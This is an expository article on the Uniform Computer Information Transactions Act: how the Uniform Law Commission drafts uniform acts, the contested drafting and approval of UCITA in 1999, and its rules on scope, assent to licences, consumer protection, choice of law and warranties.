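# The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act as a precedent for uniform state rules on AI contracts and liability

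## How uniform state laws are made

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a proposed uniform state law on contracts for software and online information. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC), a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft laws for all of them, approved it in July 1999 and urged every state to enact it. Only Virginia and Maryland did. Four other states passed laws to block it, and in 2003 the ULC stopped promoting it. At the same July meeting, the ULC approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which gives electronic records and signatures the same legal effect as paper, and 49 states now have it. *An Introduction to The Uniform Law Commission* (Walker, 2025) lists UETA among the ULC's "signature" acts and UCITA among those that "don't make it out of the gate".

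### Fifty bodies of law

Most United States law on contracts and torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which an injured person can sue) is state law. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Courts in each state developed their own rules on contracts and torts, and each legislature has added statutes. Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to displace much of this law, which lawyers call preemption. It has displaced some of it but has never enacted a general law of contracts or torts. Since 1938, when the Supreme Court decided *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, federal courts have also had to apply state law to most such disputes.

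A software firm that sells in all 50 states on one standard form needs to know whether, in each state, the form binds a customer who clicked a button, whether a cap on damages will hold, and how long the customer has to sue. Where the answers differ, the firm can pay lawyers to write several versions, write one that satisfies the most demanding state, or use one version everywhere and accept that some courts will not enforce parts of it. Customers who move or buy from a seller in another state may lose a protection without knowing it. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) says in *About Us* that its work spares people and businesses some of these problems, though it does not estimate the savings.

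*Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary, 2018) recounts that the ULC's founders were also motivated by fear that if state laws stayed inconsistent, Congress would impose a federal rule and federal courts would interpret it. They thought it better for the states to agree among themselves. Their successors still make this argument. In its *2024 Report of the Commission to Promote Uniform Legislation* (2025), the Hawaii Commission to Promote Uniform Legislation told its legislature that either the states solve the problem of differing laws or the issues move to Congress.

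Uniformity has drawbacks. States sometimes differ because their voters want different things, and a bad rule does more harm in 50 states than in one. The benefit of uniformity also depends on how many states enact the text. If 45 do, a national firm can nearly ignore the differences between states, but if only five do, the firm has one more variant to learn. The first legislatures to act therefore take on a new statute before getting much of the benefit of uniformity, and a legislator who doubts that other states will follow has a decent reason to wait.

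### The commissioners

Seven states founded the ULC in 1892, and every state had joined by 1912. It now has 53 delegations, including those from the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. In the UCITA years it was called the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), the name on the title page of its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*. It became the Uniform Law Commission in 2007.

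Each jurisdiction decides how many commissioners to send and who appoints them. In most states, the governor does. Maryland's governor appoints three, according to the state statute on FindLaw. Virginia's governor also appoints three, and the head of the legislature's drafting office is automatically a commissioner, according to the Virginia commissioners' *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026). In Illinois, the governor fills five seats and four party leaders in the legislature fill one each, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *Report of the Illinois Delegation to the National Conference of Commissioners* (2024). Commissioners who have served for 20 years can stay on as life members.

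All commissioners must be lawyers, and they serve without a salary. Most are practitioners, judges or law professors. Walker puts the membership at between 325 and 350, of whom 30 to 40 sit in a state legislature. Most of the commissioners who approve a uniform act therefore have no vote on whether their own state enacts it.

The states also supply most of the money. The Virginia commissioners report that the ULC asked the states for about $3.6 million towards a budget of about $5.2 million for fiscal year 2026. Grants and publishing royalties help cover the rest. The ULC accepts outside money on the understanding that no donor may dictate the contents of an act.

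### From proposal to vote

Anyone may propose a subject, including commissioners, bar associations, state agencies and industry groups. The Committee on Scope and Program screens the proposals and advises the Executive Committee, which decides. A study committee usually comes next. It has about a year to find out what state law already provides and whether legislatures would be likely to enact a common text, but it does not do the drafting. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *New Project Criteria*, 12 to 15 new studies would ideally begin each year, and the best five or six would go on to drafting.

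When choosing among proposed projects, commissioners consider whether many states are likely to adopt the act, given who would probably support or oppose it. They also consider whether federal law might preempt it and whether social, economic or political controversy could defeat it. They look more favorably on a project that would help shape the law in a newly emerging area. This aim is in tension with the search for consensus, because interested parties in such areas often have not decided what they want, or have settled on incompatible goals.

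If the Executive Committee agrees, the ULC's president appoints a drafting committee. The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* describes the usual cast:

- a chair and several other commissioners, from various states;
- a reporter, usually a law professor who knows the subject, who writes the text;
- an adviser from the American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of lawyers, and often further advisers from its specialist sections;
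- observers, whom interested groups send.

Meetings are open to the public, the drafts go online, and everyone in the room may speak. Only the commissioners vote.

That division between voice and vote matters most in commercial law, where meetings are more crowded. Advisers and observers regularly outnumber commissioners by two or three to one at meetings on the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the state commercial law that affects nearly every business contract, according to the Virginia commissioners. They bring expertise that the ULC could not afford to buy, but they also represent the interests that the act will bind. Attendance is free but takes days of a lawyer's time, several times a year for several years, which a trade association can usually spare more easily than a consumer group can.

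Each summer the draft goes before the whole ULC, sitting as the Committee of the Whole. Someone reads the text aloud line by line, and commissioners from every state question the drafters and propose changes. The Uniform Law Commission's *Constitution, Bylaws, and Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Conference* (2023) requires this at no fewer than two annual meetings, unless three-quarters of the Executive Committee or a majority of the states at the meeting waives the second. Few drafts come through unchanged. An act generally takes four years or more from first study to final approval, according to Dahlberg and Morris in *The Uniform Law Process Takes its Time*.

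The last step is a vote by states. Each delegation has one vote, whatever the size of its state, and a delegation that splits evenly has none. Under the older rule, which Gary described as still in force in 2018, an act needed the votes of 20 delegations or of a majority of those present, whichever was greater. That meant 27 votes with all 53 delegations present, and 20 votes with 37 or fewer present. The constitution as amended in 2023 requires the votes of 30 states, which is more than a majority of all 53, although the ULC still gave the number as 20 in its notice of *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026).

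### From approval to law

An act approved by the ULC becomes law in a state only when that state's legislature enacts it, through the same process as any other bill. The legislature may change the text or ignore it. No state enacted the Uniform Statute of Limitations Act of 1937, for example.

After the ULC votes to approve an act, it customarily asks the ABA's House of Delegates, the association's policy-making assembly, to approve it before the act goes to state legislatures. A refusal does not invalidate the act, but legislators may take note of it. Gary gives two examples. The House declined to approve the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act in 1971, then approved it in 1974 after the ULC had amended it. It declined to approve the Collaborative Law Act in 2010 and again in 2011, although the ULC had made changes to meet its objections. Because an ABA adviser works with the drafters throughout,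 a refusal suggests that they did not heed the adviser's warnings or that the wider profession saw something the adviser had not.

The ULC can also revise an act after approving it. Under the current constitution, the Executive Committee may adopt an amendment between annual meetings, for example to remove an ambiguity or address an unforeseen objection. The amendment stands unless members from at least three states object within 30 days. Withdrawing the ULC's recommendation is harder, because the Executive Committee may suspend it between meetings only for an "imperative reason".

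Promoting the act is then largely the commissioners' job. They have a duty to seek the introduction and enactment of uniform acts that are "appropriate for their State", which leaves them some discretion. Gary writes that Wisconsin's commissioners usually wait for the state bar's specialists to comment, and by tradition do not push acts that they perceive as politically controversial. Bills introduced there are commonly amended, sometimes so much that the result no longer counts as the uniform act. The ULC's staff or the act's drafters decide what counts by judging whether a state's version is virtually identical or substantially similar. States counted as having enacted the same act can therefore have versions that differ a good deal.

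How much variation is tolerable depends on whether the text is a uniform act or a model act. The ULC urges every state to enact a *uniform act* word for word. A *model act* is a guide that states may adapt or enact in part, and it can achieve most of its purpose even if they do. The Executive Committee assigns the label, normally shortly before the text is final. It chooses "uniform" if it expects many states to enact the text and if uniformity among them is a principal objective. The label can change later. The ULC approved the Uniform Marital Property Act in 1983 but reclassified it as a model act after only Wisconsin enacted it.

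### The American Law Institute and the commercial code

The ULC produces one set of laws, the UCC, jointly with the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and lawyers that restates existing law and proposes improvements. The two organizations began the code in the 1940s and took ten years to draft it. Enactment across the country took another 14 years. The code has separate articles for sales, leases, bank deposits, secured loans and other subjects. Article 2, on sales of goods, is in force in every state except Louisiana.

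A new or revised UCC article needs the approval of both the ULC and the ALI. Governors do not appoint the ALI's members, who have no duty to promote the text in their home states, so their vote is a separate judgement on its quality. Their vote also carries weight with legislatures, which have long enacted UCC revisions as routine upkeep. If the ALI declines, the ULC may still issue the text on its own, but only as a free-standing uniform act outside the code.

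### What a contract statute can and cannot settle

Contracts seldom cover everything. If a shop sells a laptop and neither side mentions quality, Article 2 adds a promise by the seller that the laptop is fit for ordinary use. The parties may agree otherwise, and a seller who follows the required form can sell the laptop "as is". A rule that applies unless the parties choose something else is a *default rule*. A *mandatory rule* applies whatever they agree. For example, no contract under the UCC can disclaim the duty of good faith.

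When two companies bargain over each clause, default rules mostly save time. But when one side writes a standard form that the other can only accept or reject, the writer can replace every default that would cost it money. A statute full of customer-friendly defaults may therefore leave customers with very little protection, and serious arguments over contract statutes tend to be about which rules are mandatory and how easily a form can displace the others.

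A form contract can also name the state whose law will govern it, through a *choice-of-law clause*. Courts generally enforce these clauses, but may refuse if the chosen state has no reasonable connection to the deal, or if its law would violate a fundamental policy of the state whose law would otherwise apply. The clauses give a national seller some of the benefit of uniformity without a uniform act, because the seller can put all its customers under one state's law. They also mean that a statute enacted in one state can reach people in the other 49, who had no say in electing its legislature. They don't help much with injuries to strangers. A pedestrian hurt by a defective machine has signed no contract, so a court will choose the governing law under its own rules, often the law of the state where the accident happened.

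Someone who buys a book owns that copy and may lend it, resell it or write in it. Software firms usually say that they do not sell copies but grant a *licence*, a permission to use the program on stated conditions. Those conditions may forbid resale, limit the number of machines or end the permission after a year. Federal copyright law determines what the firm owns, while state contract law determines whether the customer agreed to the conditions and what happens if the program does not work. Article 2 was written for sales, in which ownership passes to the buyer, and for goods, meaning movable things. Many courts have applied it to boxed programs sold in shops because they resemble goods. It fits downloaded programs less well, and it fits access to a database that stays on the supplier's computers even less well.

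## The drafting of UCITA, to July 1999

### Software under the law of sales

By the late 1980s, courts were regularly applying Article 2, the UCC's law on sales of goods, to contracts for computer systems and software, because no other law fitted better. Whether a contract was for goods or services could determine which claims a buyer could bring. Boss, Weinberg and Woodward (1989), in *Scope of the Uniform Commercial Code*, describe a New York case in which a typesetting firm sued AT&T over communications equipment that did not work. The court decided that the firm had bought goods, which meant it could sue for breach of warranty but not for negligence. A firm that had mainly bought services could sue for negligence but usually not for breach of warranty.

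Another New York court held that a licensed software package was goods because it was tangible and movable, even though the supplier kept the copyright. The supplier then argued that it had sold nothing, because it had never given up title. The court answered that a licence could fall under Article 2 if its economic effect was close enough to that of a sale, as some courts had said of equipment leases. It could not tell without a trial whether this licence was close enough.

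Suppliers and customers also fought over standard terms that the customer first saw after paying. Some publishers put the terms in the box, and they took effect when the customer opened the package (*shrink-wrap* terms). Others showed them on the screen during installation, with a button to accept them (*click-wrap* terms). In 1991, one federal appeals court refused to enforce such terms because the buyer had not expressly agreed to them, but another court enforced them in 1996. Murphy (2000), in *It's Just Another Little Bit of History Repeating*, attributes part of the demand for a new law to such inconsistent rulings.

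The proposal for a statute came from a bar association task force. Raymond Nimmer, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote the task force's report. The ULC responded by appointing a study committee, with Nimmer as its reporter, and by August 1989 the committee had recommended drafting a statute on software contracts. Few people objected at this stage. O'Rourke, in *The ALI's Principles of Software Contracting*, recalls that the debate was over the form of the law, not whether there should be one.

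### From Article 2 to Article 2B

In 1991, a joint study committee of the ULC and the ALI proposed revising Article 2 to cover software. Nimmer, now the project's "technology reporter", suggested a "hub and spoke" design, with general principles of contract law as the hub and separate chapters on sales of goods and on licences as the spokes. *Examining the Impact of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (Kinstlick, 2000) gives a business customer's account of what followed. Makers of custom software had argued against any uniform law, but publishers of mass-market programs were coming to dominate the industry, and they liked Nimmer's design.

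The ULC's Executive Committee abandoned it in 1995 and agreed to a separate UCC article for software contracts, which the Business Software Alliance, a trade association to which Microsoft belonged, had proposed. The committee drafting the new Article 2 had recommended against this. Nimmer said the reason for the decision was that licences raise very different commercial and practical questions from sales. The separate text became Article 2B. Nimmer was again the reporter, and Carlyle Ring, a Washington lawyer, chaired the drafting committee.

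The project's scope had grown in the meantime. According to Murphy, the drafters began with software, then added online databases, then CD-ROMs and other digital products, and by 1995 were writing rules for licensing information in general. Goldman, in *UCC 2B/UCITA Resurrected*, thinks that a software article seemed eminently logical at the time, but singles out the decision to treat software and data alike as a possible mistake. That decision certainly gave more people something to lose, including newspapers and film studios that might have ignored a law limited to software.

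### The drafting meetings

The Article 2B committee had members from both sponsors. The ALI's members were David Bartlett, Amelia Boss and David Rice. *Software Engineering and UCITA* (Kaner, 2000) gives the fullest account of the observers. Kaner, a lawyer and software-testing specialist who sided with customers and independent developers, attended every meeting from the committee's second, in February 1996. Software publishers also attended, as did the legal publishers West and Lexis, which supported the draft. The Society for Information Management, with about 2,700 member companies, represented large business customers. The ALI helped pay for a representative of Ralph Nader's Consumer Project on Technology to attend, so that consumers would be represented too.

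Consumer advocates thought they had arrived too late. Ed Foster, a columnist for the trade paper *InfoWorld*, followed the meetings for four years and wrote an account that Klein attached to *High-Tech Warranty Project*, a comment sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Foster writes that the basic principles were already well entrenched when the first consumer representatives joined the meetings in early 1996. Stephen Chow, a Massachusetts commissioner who sat on the committee and dissented from its draft, told Kaner that the fundamentals had been settled as early as 1992. If so, the main choices predated Article 2B itself, and the open meetings dealt mostly with details.

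Some details did change, though not in customers' favor. A December 1996 draft would have excluded a term from the contract if the party that wrote it should have known that it would make an ordinary customer refuse the licence. The committee later dropped that rule. Software engineers and consumer advocates repeatedly proposed making publishers pay for losses from defects they knew about and did not disclose, perhaps up to $500 per customer, but the committee rejected this. In the fall of 1998, a consumer advocate and a software company's representative worked out a compromise on one issue. According to Foster, the committee accepted what the advocate had conceded but rejected what the company had offered in return.

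Business customers had similar complaints. In November 1998, the Society for Information Management wrote to Ring about "electronic self-help", a supplier's power to disable a customer's software remotely. Observers had received a committee member's proposal on the subject minutes before the committee discussed it. The society had submitted its own wording in October, by the deadline, but nobody at the meeting mentioned it.

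Most of these accounts come from people who opposed the result, and the drafters saw it differently. Ring told a Maryland legislative hearing that the text was a compromise among many interests, reached in an open process, and that its opponents were a few participants who had not got everything they wanted. Nimmer (2000), in *UCITA*, points to more than ten years of work by bar committees, drafting committees and hundreds of lawyers. The official July 1998 draft described most public statements about its effect on consumers as "political efforts to mislead". Kaner, though a critic of UCITA, also attended some of the meetings on UETA, the ULC's act on electronic records and signatures, and thought that process excellent. That suggests that the problem was how the UCITA committee worked, or how much its subject divided the participants, more than the ULC's procedures.

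### The ALI withdraws

Washington Technology (1998) reported in June 1998 that the ULC had deferred a vote in summer 1997 to give the drafters another year, and that the draft was no closer to approval. By then, the ALI's members had begun to object.

In May 1997, members of the American Law Institute passed a resolution that would have required substantial changes to Article 2B's treatment of copyright and other intellectual property. The drafting committee responded with a clause making any provision preempted by federal law unenforceable. As Kaner points out, the US Constitution already has that effect, so the clause did not resolve the issue.

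Rice, one of the ALI's members on the committee, made a broader objection in a letter that December. Rice wrote that most of the draft's default rules were what the writer of a standard form would have chosen anyway. A customer who wanted something different would have to bargain for it, usually with no leverage and often with no direct dealings with the publisher. Rice thought the law should put that burden on the form's writer, or make more of the rules mandatory.

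At a drafting meeting in St. Louis at the start of May 1998, the ALI's director, Geoffrey Hazard, told the committee that its approach was far from traditional notions of contract. He said that lawyers think of a contract as obligations people take on voluntarily, and that non-negotiable terms arriving after the sale hardly fit that description. The next morning, someone passed round an anonymous personal attack on Hazard, which the Article 2B website later published. The same month, the ALI's members voted that the draft should go back for "fundamental revision" of its rules on how customers assent to standard forms. The committee did not make those revisions, but when the ALI insisted on a narrower subject, it cut the draft's scope from information in general to "computer information". In December 1998, a special ALI committee concluded that the draft would not be in satisfactory shape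 by the following summer.

On April 7, 1999, the two sponsors announced that Article 2B would not become part of the UCC and that the ULC would issue it alone, as the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. The ALI's governing council explained that it still had "significant reservations" about some key provisions and about the draft's "overall clarity and coherence". The ALI also said that the area "does not presently allow the sort of codification" found in the UCC. *The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (Braucher, 2000) notes that the sponsors had not parted ways on a UCC project in the code's previous 50 years. Braucher, a law professor, had co-written the motion that the ALI's members passed in 1998.

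Supporters gave a milder account. Neboyskey writes in *A Leap Forward* that the drafters came to realize information transactions would not fit into the UCC. That matches part of the ALI's statement but omits its complaints about the quality of the text, which would have applied equally to a separate act.

### "Substance, process, and product"

The ULC invited Bartlett, Boss and Rice to stay on as advisers to the renamed act's drafting committee. They declined in a memorandum of May 7, 1999, citing reasons of "substance, process, and product".

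On *product*, meaning the text itself, they wrote that the drafters had replaced general default rules with increasingly specific ones to satisfy one group after another, and so had lost the flexibility needed to keep up with fast changes in technology and contracting. On *process*, they wrote that the ULC's guiding principle seemed to be to get the draft approved quickly and start enacting it. This had led to "obviating rather than learning from strong concerns" that members of both sponsoring bodies had raised throughout the project. On *substance*, the three often disagreed, but they all thought that some of the rules that secured the support of important groups had tilted the overall balance so far that states might not adopt the act.

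This is better evidence than the observers' complaints, because the three had sat on the committee from the start and still believed that a law on software contracts was desirable. Boss had chaired the bar subcommittee that followed the first study in the 1980s, and had urged lawyers then to help shape the law for new technology instead of waiting for lawsuits. In the memorandum, written before any legislature had seen the act, the three also predicted that the concessions that won over the act's backers could lose it the votes of states.

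### What the new name changed

The text changed little when Article 2B became UCITA, but as a free-standing act it no longer needed the ALI's approval. The ALI's director told members at their May 1999 meeting that they had no power to stop the project. The ALI also lost its three places on the drafting committee.

The ULC could still ask every state to enact the act, but it could no longer present it as another update to the Uniform Commercial Code, which legislatures were used to amending. Legislators who wondered why a commercial law for software was not part of the code would soon learn that the code's other sponsor had turned it down.

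### The objectors

Consumers Union, a consumer group, wrote to the ALI's members about Article 2B as early as April 1997, and objections multiplied in the weeks before the ULC's 1999 annual meeting. Kaner lists dozens of letters, and the table gives the dates of the main ones.

| Who wrote | When |
|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery | October 7, 1998, and July 12, 1999 |
| Library associations | October 8, 1998, and July 12, 1999 |
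| FTC staff | October 30, 1998, and July 9, 1999 |
| 50 professors of intellectual property law | November 17, 1998 |
| Film, broadcasting, cable, recording, newspaper and magazine associations | December 7, 1998, and May 10, 1999 |
| American Intellectual Property Law Association | July 16, 1999 |
| State attorneys general | July 23 and 28, 1999 |

Braucher adds 45 professors of contract and commercial law, who objected on behalf of business customers as well as consumers. Librarians feared that licence terms would stop them from lending, archiving or accepting donated works. The intellectual property lawyers thought publishers would use contracts to take away rights that copyright law gives users. Software engineers expected publishers to ship worse products if they bore less of the cost of defects. The American Hotel & Motel Association wrote on July 22 that the act was so broad and unbalanced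 that the states were unlikely to enact it uniformly.

Sources differ on how many state attorneys general signed. Attorneys general are the states' chief legal officers, and in most states they also enforce consumer protection law. In *Closing Notes on UCITA*, Kaner (1999) counted 25 that October, while Braucher counted 24 in August 2000. The counts differ because 24 attorneys general signed, and the twenty-fifth signer was Georgia's consumer protection administrator. Eleven of the attorneys general added their names on July 28, the day before the vote. They told the ULC that the drafters' notes "incorrectly present the proposed statute as balanced" and as preserving consumer protection law.

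On July 13, the general counsels and other officers of 18 companies wrote in support of the act, as did a coalition that included Compaq, DaimlerChrysler, the American Stock Exchange and the main software trade associations. The recording industry dropped its opposition the same month, in return for having its own transactions excluded from the act. Foster was present when the drafting committee considered the industry's wording. Committee members said they did not know exactly what it meant, but they adopted all of it after one of them argued that "the affected industry wants it".

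### The vote in Denver

The sponsors had serious reasons for going ahead. Nimmer argued that software and online services were central to the economy, yet the law on them was an unclear mixture of Article 2 and judge-made rules that varied between states. Over 40 states had already passed some law on electronic commerce, often inconsistent with other states' laws, and more would follow without a common text. Murphy quotes another supporter, who thought it irresponsible to make one of the country's largest industries wait years for courts to decide, case by case, whether its ordinary contracts were valid. Nimmer also thought many critics simply distrusted contracts and markets, and wanted a regulatory statute rather than the commercial one the drafters were trying to write.

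According to Braucher, the ULC's president conceded that the text had flaws and urged the commissioners to approve it so that it could have a "field test" in the legislatures.

The UCC's history partly supports this argument. Only Pennsylvania had enacted the original code when New York, the most important commercial state, began a long study of it in the 1950s. Other states held back. The sponsors revised the code in response to New York's suggestions, and nearly every state then enacted it. But both sponsors supported that code, and they had already spent years answering objections from banks and warehouse companies. When UCITA went to the states, one of those two sponsors and nearly half the country's attorneys general still objected to it. A field test is also an odd use of a uniform act, because legislatures expected to find and fix its flaws will probably fix them in different ways,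 recreating the variety the act was meant to remove.

The commissioners debated UCITA for several days in Denver. Opponents moved to postpone the decision by tabling the act, and they forced a roll call of the states. The motion, which Kinstlick calls unprecedented, got about a dozen votes.

At the same meeting, the ULC's leaders halted debate on the revised Article 2 and postponed the vote on it for at least a year. Manufacturers had attacked that draft as too friendly to consumers. Foster thought the Article 2 draft was further along than UCITA and had less imposing opponents, and took the postponement as a sign that the leaders gave manufacturers' objections more weight than those of UCITA's opponents.

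On July 29, 1999, the ULC approved UCITA by 43 votes to 6, so at least half of the delegations that had wanted to table the act did not vote against it. At most ten of the ULC's 53 delegations opposed the act, abstained or were absent. Even if all ten came from states whose attorney general had signed the letters, 14 delegations must have voted for an act that their own state's attorney general objected to.

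The following week, Nimmer testified for Microsoft as a paid expert witness in a tax case. The case had nothing to do with UCITA, and Nimmer had told the ULC's executive director about it that spring, as ULC rules required. Foster was sure the fee had not influenced the drafting, but objected that many committee members had not known about it and that nobody had officially told the commissioners who voted. By September, representatives from at least three states had announced plans to sponsor the act in their legislatures (Reed Smith, 1999).

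## What UCITA provided

The act that the ULC sent to the states had more than 100 sections and 66 defined terms. In August 2000, the ULC amended it to exclude more industries and to ban suppliers from disabling software remotely in retail deals. Legislatures considered this amended version, the official *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*, until the ULC took up further amendments in 2002.

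Much of UCITA's text was borrowed. Three commissioners reviewed its wording in 2002, after an ABA working group complained that it was hard to understand. According to NCCUSL's *Report of Subcommittee on Clarity* (2002), issued under the ULC's old name, they understood that perhaps as much as 75 percent of the text came from the UCC, UETA, other uniform acts and the ULC's standard provisions. The report gives no count for that figure, and Nimmer says that the electronic commerce rules in other uniform acts originated in UCITA, which would make part of the figure circular. Borrowed text can still change the law a good deal, because a rule written for sales may work differently for licences, and one added exception can reverse a result.

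### Scope

UCITA applied to agreements to create, modify, transfer or license *computer information*. Section 102 defined this as electronic information that comes from a computer or is in a form that a computer can process, along with its packaging and documentation. The act covered contracts for a game on a disc, a custom programming job and a subscription to an online database. It did not cover an order for a printed book just because the customer placed it by e-mail.

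Section 103 excluded financial and insurance services, sound recordings, most employment contracts and regulated telephone services. It also excluded contracts for films and broadcasts, except in the mass market. UCITA therefore did not cover a studio's production deals, but it could cover a contract under which a member of the public downloaded a film.

When a product combined goods and software, UCITA normally governed the software and Article 2 the goods. For a program built into the goods, UCITA applied only if the goods were a computer or a computer accessory, or if people ordinarily bought such goods largely to use the program. Nimmer described this scope as narrow and said it left out cars and television sets. Braucher replied that the act defined "computer" as almost any electronic device that processes digital information by following instructions, which describes many products that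 contain a chip. Under the official comments, courts were to use common sense, but legislatures do not enact the comments, and many states do not print them with the statute.

Section 104 also allowed the parties to put a whole transaction under UCITA if computer information was a material part of it, or to opt out, because the sponsors generally believed that contracting parties should choose their own rules. An opt-in clause could not remove mandatory consumer protections, and in a mass-market deal it had to be conspicuous. The parties also could not opt in on the basis of an excluded program that was "sold or leased as part of goods", such as the software in a car's brakes.

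Braucher thought a carmaker could avoid this last limit by licensing the brake software instead of selling it, and could then put the whole car sale under UCITA. The comments supported this reading and defined "material" as anything more than trivial. A buyer who later rejected the terms could return the software for a refund but would have to keep the car, because section 102 defined "return" to cover only the computer information. By May 2002, after the ABA group's criticism, the ULC was considering a proposal to delete section 104.

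### Which rules a form could change

Almost every rule in UCITA was a default rule. Section 113 allowed the parties to vary any provision except those it listed. No contract could remove the duty of good faith or a court's power to strike out an *unconscionable* (grossly unfair) term. The list also protected specified limits on choice of law, the requirements for assent, the rules on mass-market licences and the restrictions on remote disabling.

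Nimmer pointed out that Article 2 also lets parties vary its rules. He thought a statute that tried to regulate contracts in such a fast-moving industry would fail or do harm.

Braucher objected that the list omitted sections 704 and 304, which meant that a standard form could take away the rights they gave mass-market customers. Section 704 allowed these customers to refuse a copy that did not conform to the contract. Section 304 approved a procedure for changing the terms of a continuing contract, under which they could end the contract if the supplier changed an important term. Nimmer nevertheless counted section 304 among UCITA's new consumer protections. It protected customers only if the supplier's form kept it in place, and it left changes made by any other procedure to other law.

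### Assent before and after payment

Under section 112, a customer could agree to a document by signing it or by doing something, such as clicking a button, that the customer had reason to know would look like agreement. The customer first needed an "opportunity to review" the terms, meaning that a reasonable person would have noticed them and could have read them, whether or not the customer did. Before a download, a noticeable on-screen icon leading to the terms was enough, as Reed Smith told its clients in 1999. Section 208 then bound the customer to every enforceable term in the document, including terms the customer did not know about or understand.

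Courts already treated a click on a clearly labelled button as assent, as Wiggin and Dana's *E-Commerce UCITA The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* notes. The main fight was over terms that customers first saw after paying. Section 112 allowed these if a customer who rejected them could get a refund. Section 209 added rules for mass-market licences:

- The customer had to agree no later than the first use of the program.
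- A customer who refused could recover the reasonable cost of returning the program as well as its price.
- If the customer had to install the program to read the licence, and this altered the computer, the customer could also recover the foreseeable cost of restoring it.
- Unconscionable terms did not become part of the licence, and neither did terms that conflicted with what the parties had expressly agreed.

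Courts had disagreed in the 1990s about whether such licences were enforceable, and UCITA would have settled the question in publishers' favour in every state that enacted it. The payments on top of the refund were new.

Nimmer argued that the rule reflected normal business practice. The whole software industry used these licences, most courts enforced them, and parties in many trades start work before they have settled all the terms. A licence could also give customers more rights than they would get by buying a copy. Braucher considered the refund close to meaningless. A customer who has paid for a program and wants to use it will click "I agree", which ends the right to return it. Braucher wrote that publishers offered refunds without any statute requiring them, and knew that few people took them. Late disclosure also makes it hard for customers to shop for better terms and for journalists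 to compare them.

Neither of them gives figures on how many customers returned software. But Braucher's argument is particularly strong for online sales, where a supplier can show the terms before payment at almost no cost. Section 211 gave online suppliers a safe way to do this. They could display the terms or a reference to them prominently beside the product, or announce that the terms were available and send them promptly on request. Either way, they had to let customers print or save the terms. Section 211 was optional, however, and a supplier could still show the terms after payment and rely on the refund. Braucher reports that ULC representatives vigorously opposed making earlier disclosure compulsory.

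The protection for express agreements was also weaker than it looked. Nimmer wrote that a standard form could not change what the parties had expressly agreed, but section 209 made this subject to section 301. That section, like Article 2, excluded evidence of earlier promises that contradicted a document the parties intended as final. A customer might therefore lose if a salesperson had promised that a program would run on an old computer but the licence said otherwise.

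UCITA did help some businesses by extending its mass-market protections beyond consumers to firms that bought software at retail on the terms offered to the public. Towle's *Mass Market Transactions in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* gives the example of an accountant who buys one computer for the family and an identical one for a home office. Most consumer statutes protect only the family purchase, but UCITA's mass-market rules would have covered the software on both computers. The rules did not cover a business customer's site licence, custom program or contract for online access.

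### Consumer protection statutes

Under section 105, a consumer protection statute prevailed if it conflicted with UCITA or with a contract that UCITA governed, with four exceptions for electronic dealings. If a state statute required a written document or a signature, an electronic equivalent was enough. UCITA also supplied its own tests of whether a term was conspicuous and whether the customer had consented.

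Nimmer said UCITA therefore left the substance of consumer law alone and consumers would be better off than under Article 2. Braucher thought the last two exceptions seriously weakened consumer protection, because a bold heading deep in a long document could count as conspicuous and a click after payment could count as consent.

Braucher also doubted that the main rule would preserve much. Most consumer statutes protect people who buy goods or services, and courts had usually treated retail software as goods. UCITA called the same transaction a licence of computer information, so publishers could argue that the older statutes did not apply to software. If that argument succeeded, there would be no conflict for section 105 to resolve.

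The ULC later conceded part of this in a revised note for legislators, reproduced in the 2002 report by NCCUSL. It warned that many consumer statutes cover goods or services but not intangible things, and told states to review them. Maryland had already amended its consumer protection statute to cover UCITA contracts. In August 2000, the ULC added the industry exclusions from Virginia and Maryland to the uniform text, but not Maryland's consumer amendments.

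At the same meeting, it added section 905, which stated that UCITA's rules on electronic records superseded E-SIGN, the federal electronic signatures law of 2000. E-SIGN requires a consumer's affirmative consent before a business can replace a required written notice with an electronic one. Braucher expected section 905 to fail in court, because a state may displace that part of E-SIGN only with alternative procedures consistent with it, and UCITA had no equivalent protections.

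### Choice of law and forum

Section 109 let the parties to a contract choose the law of any state or country, without the usual requirement that the place have a reasonable connection to the deal. In a consumer contract, their choice could not override the mandatory rules of the place whose law would have applied if they had not chosen.

The jurisdiction whose mandatory consumer protections applied depended on how the program reached the customer. If the contract required delivery of a disc, it was the place of delivery, usually the consumer's home state. If the customer downloaded the program or used it online, it was the supplier's location, or its chief executive office if it had several offices. An Ohio consumer who ordered a disc would keep Ohio's mandatory protections, but one who downloaded the same program from a California company would have only California's.

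Nimmer said that any other rule for online deals would force suppliers to comply with the laws of every state and country, which was impossible. He also said that the existing rules for contracts without a choice-of-law clause were chaotic, because states followed different approaches. The first argument is good for a small supplier that does not know where its customers live, but weaker for one that takes card payments and has their billing addresses.

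A contract could also say where any lawsuit had to take place. Section 110 enforced such a clause unless the choice was "unreasonable and unjust". Nimmer wrote that this followed the US Supreme Court, and that suppliers needed certainty because courts had already issued more than 100 decisions on where people could sue over Internet dealings. Braucher stressed that a customer had to prove both, and that a supplier could always cite its own convenience as a reason for its choice. Someone with a complaint about a $100 program is unlikely to sue in a distant state. Braucher added that enacting UCITA would bring a state software companies' lawsuits but not the companies themselves, because they could choose its law and courts without moving there.

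### Warranties and remedies

UCITA adapted Article 2's warranties to software. Under section 402, a supplier's factual claims about a program, including those in advertising, could become binding promises. Section 403 added an implied promise that the program was fit for ordinary use. If the supplier knew a customer's particular purpose and knew the customer was relying on its skill, section 405 added an implied promise that the program would suit that purpose.

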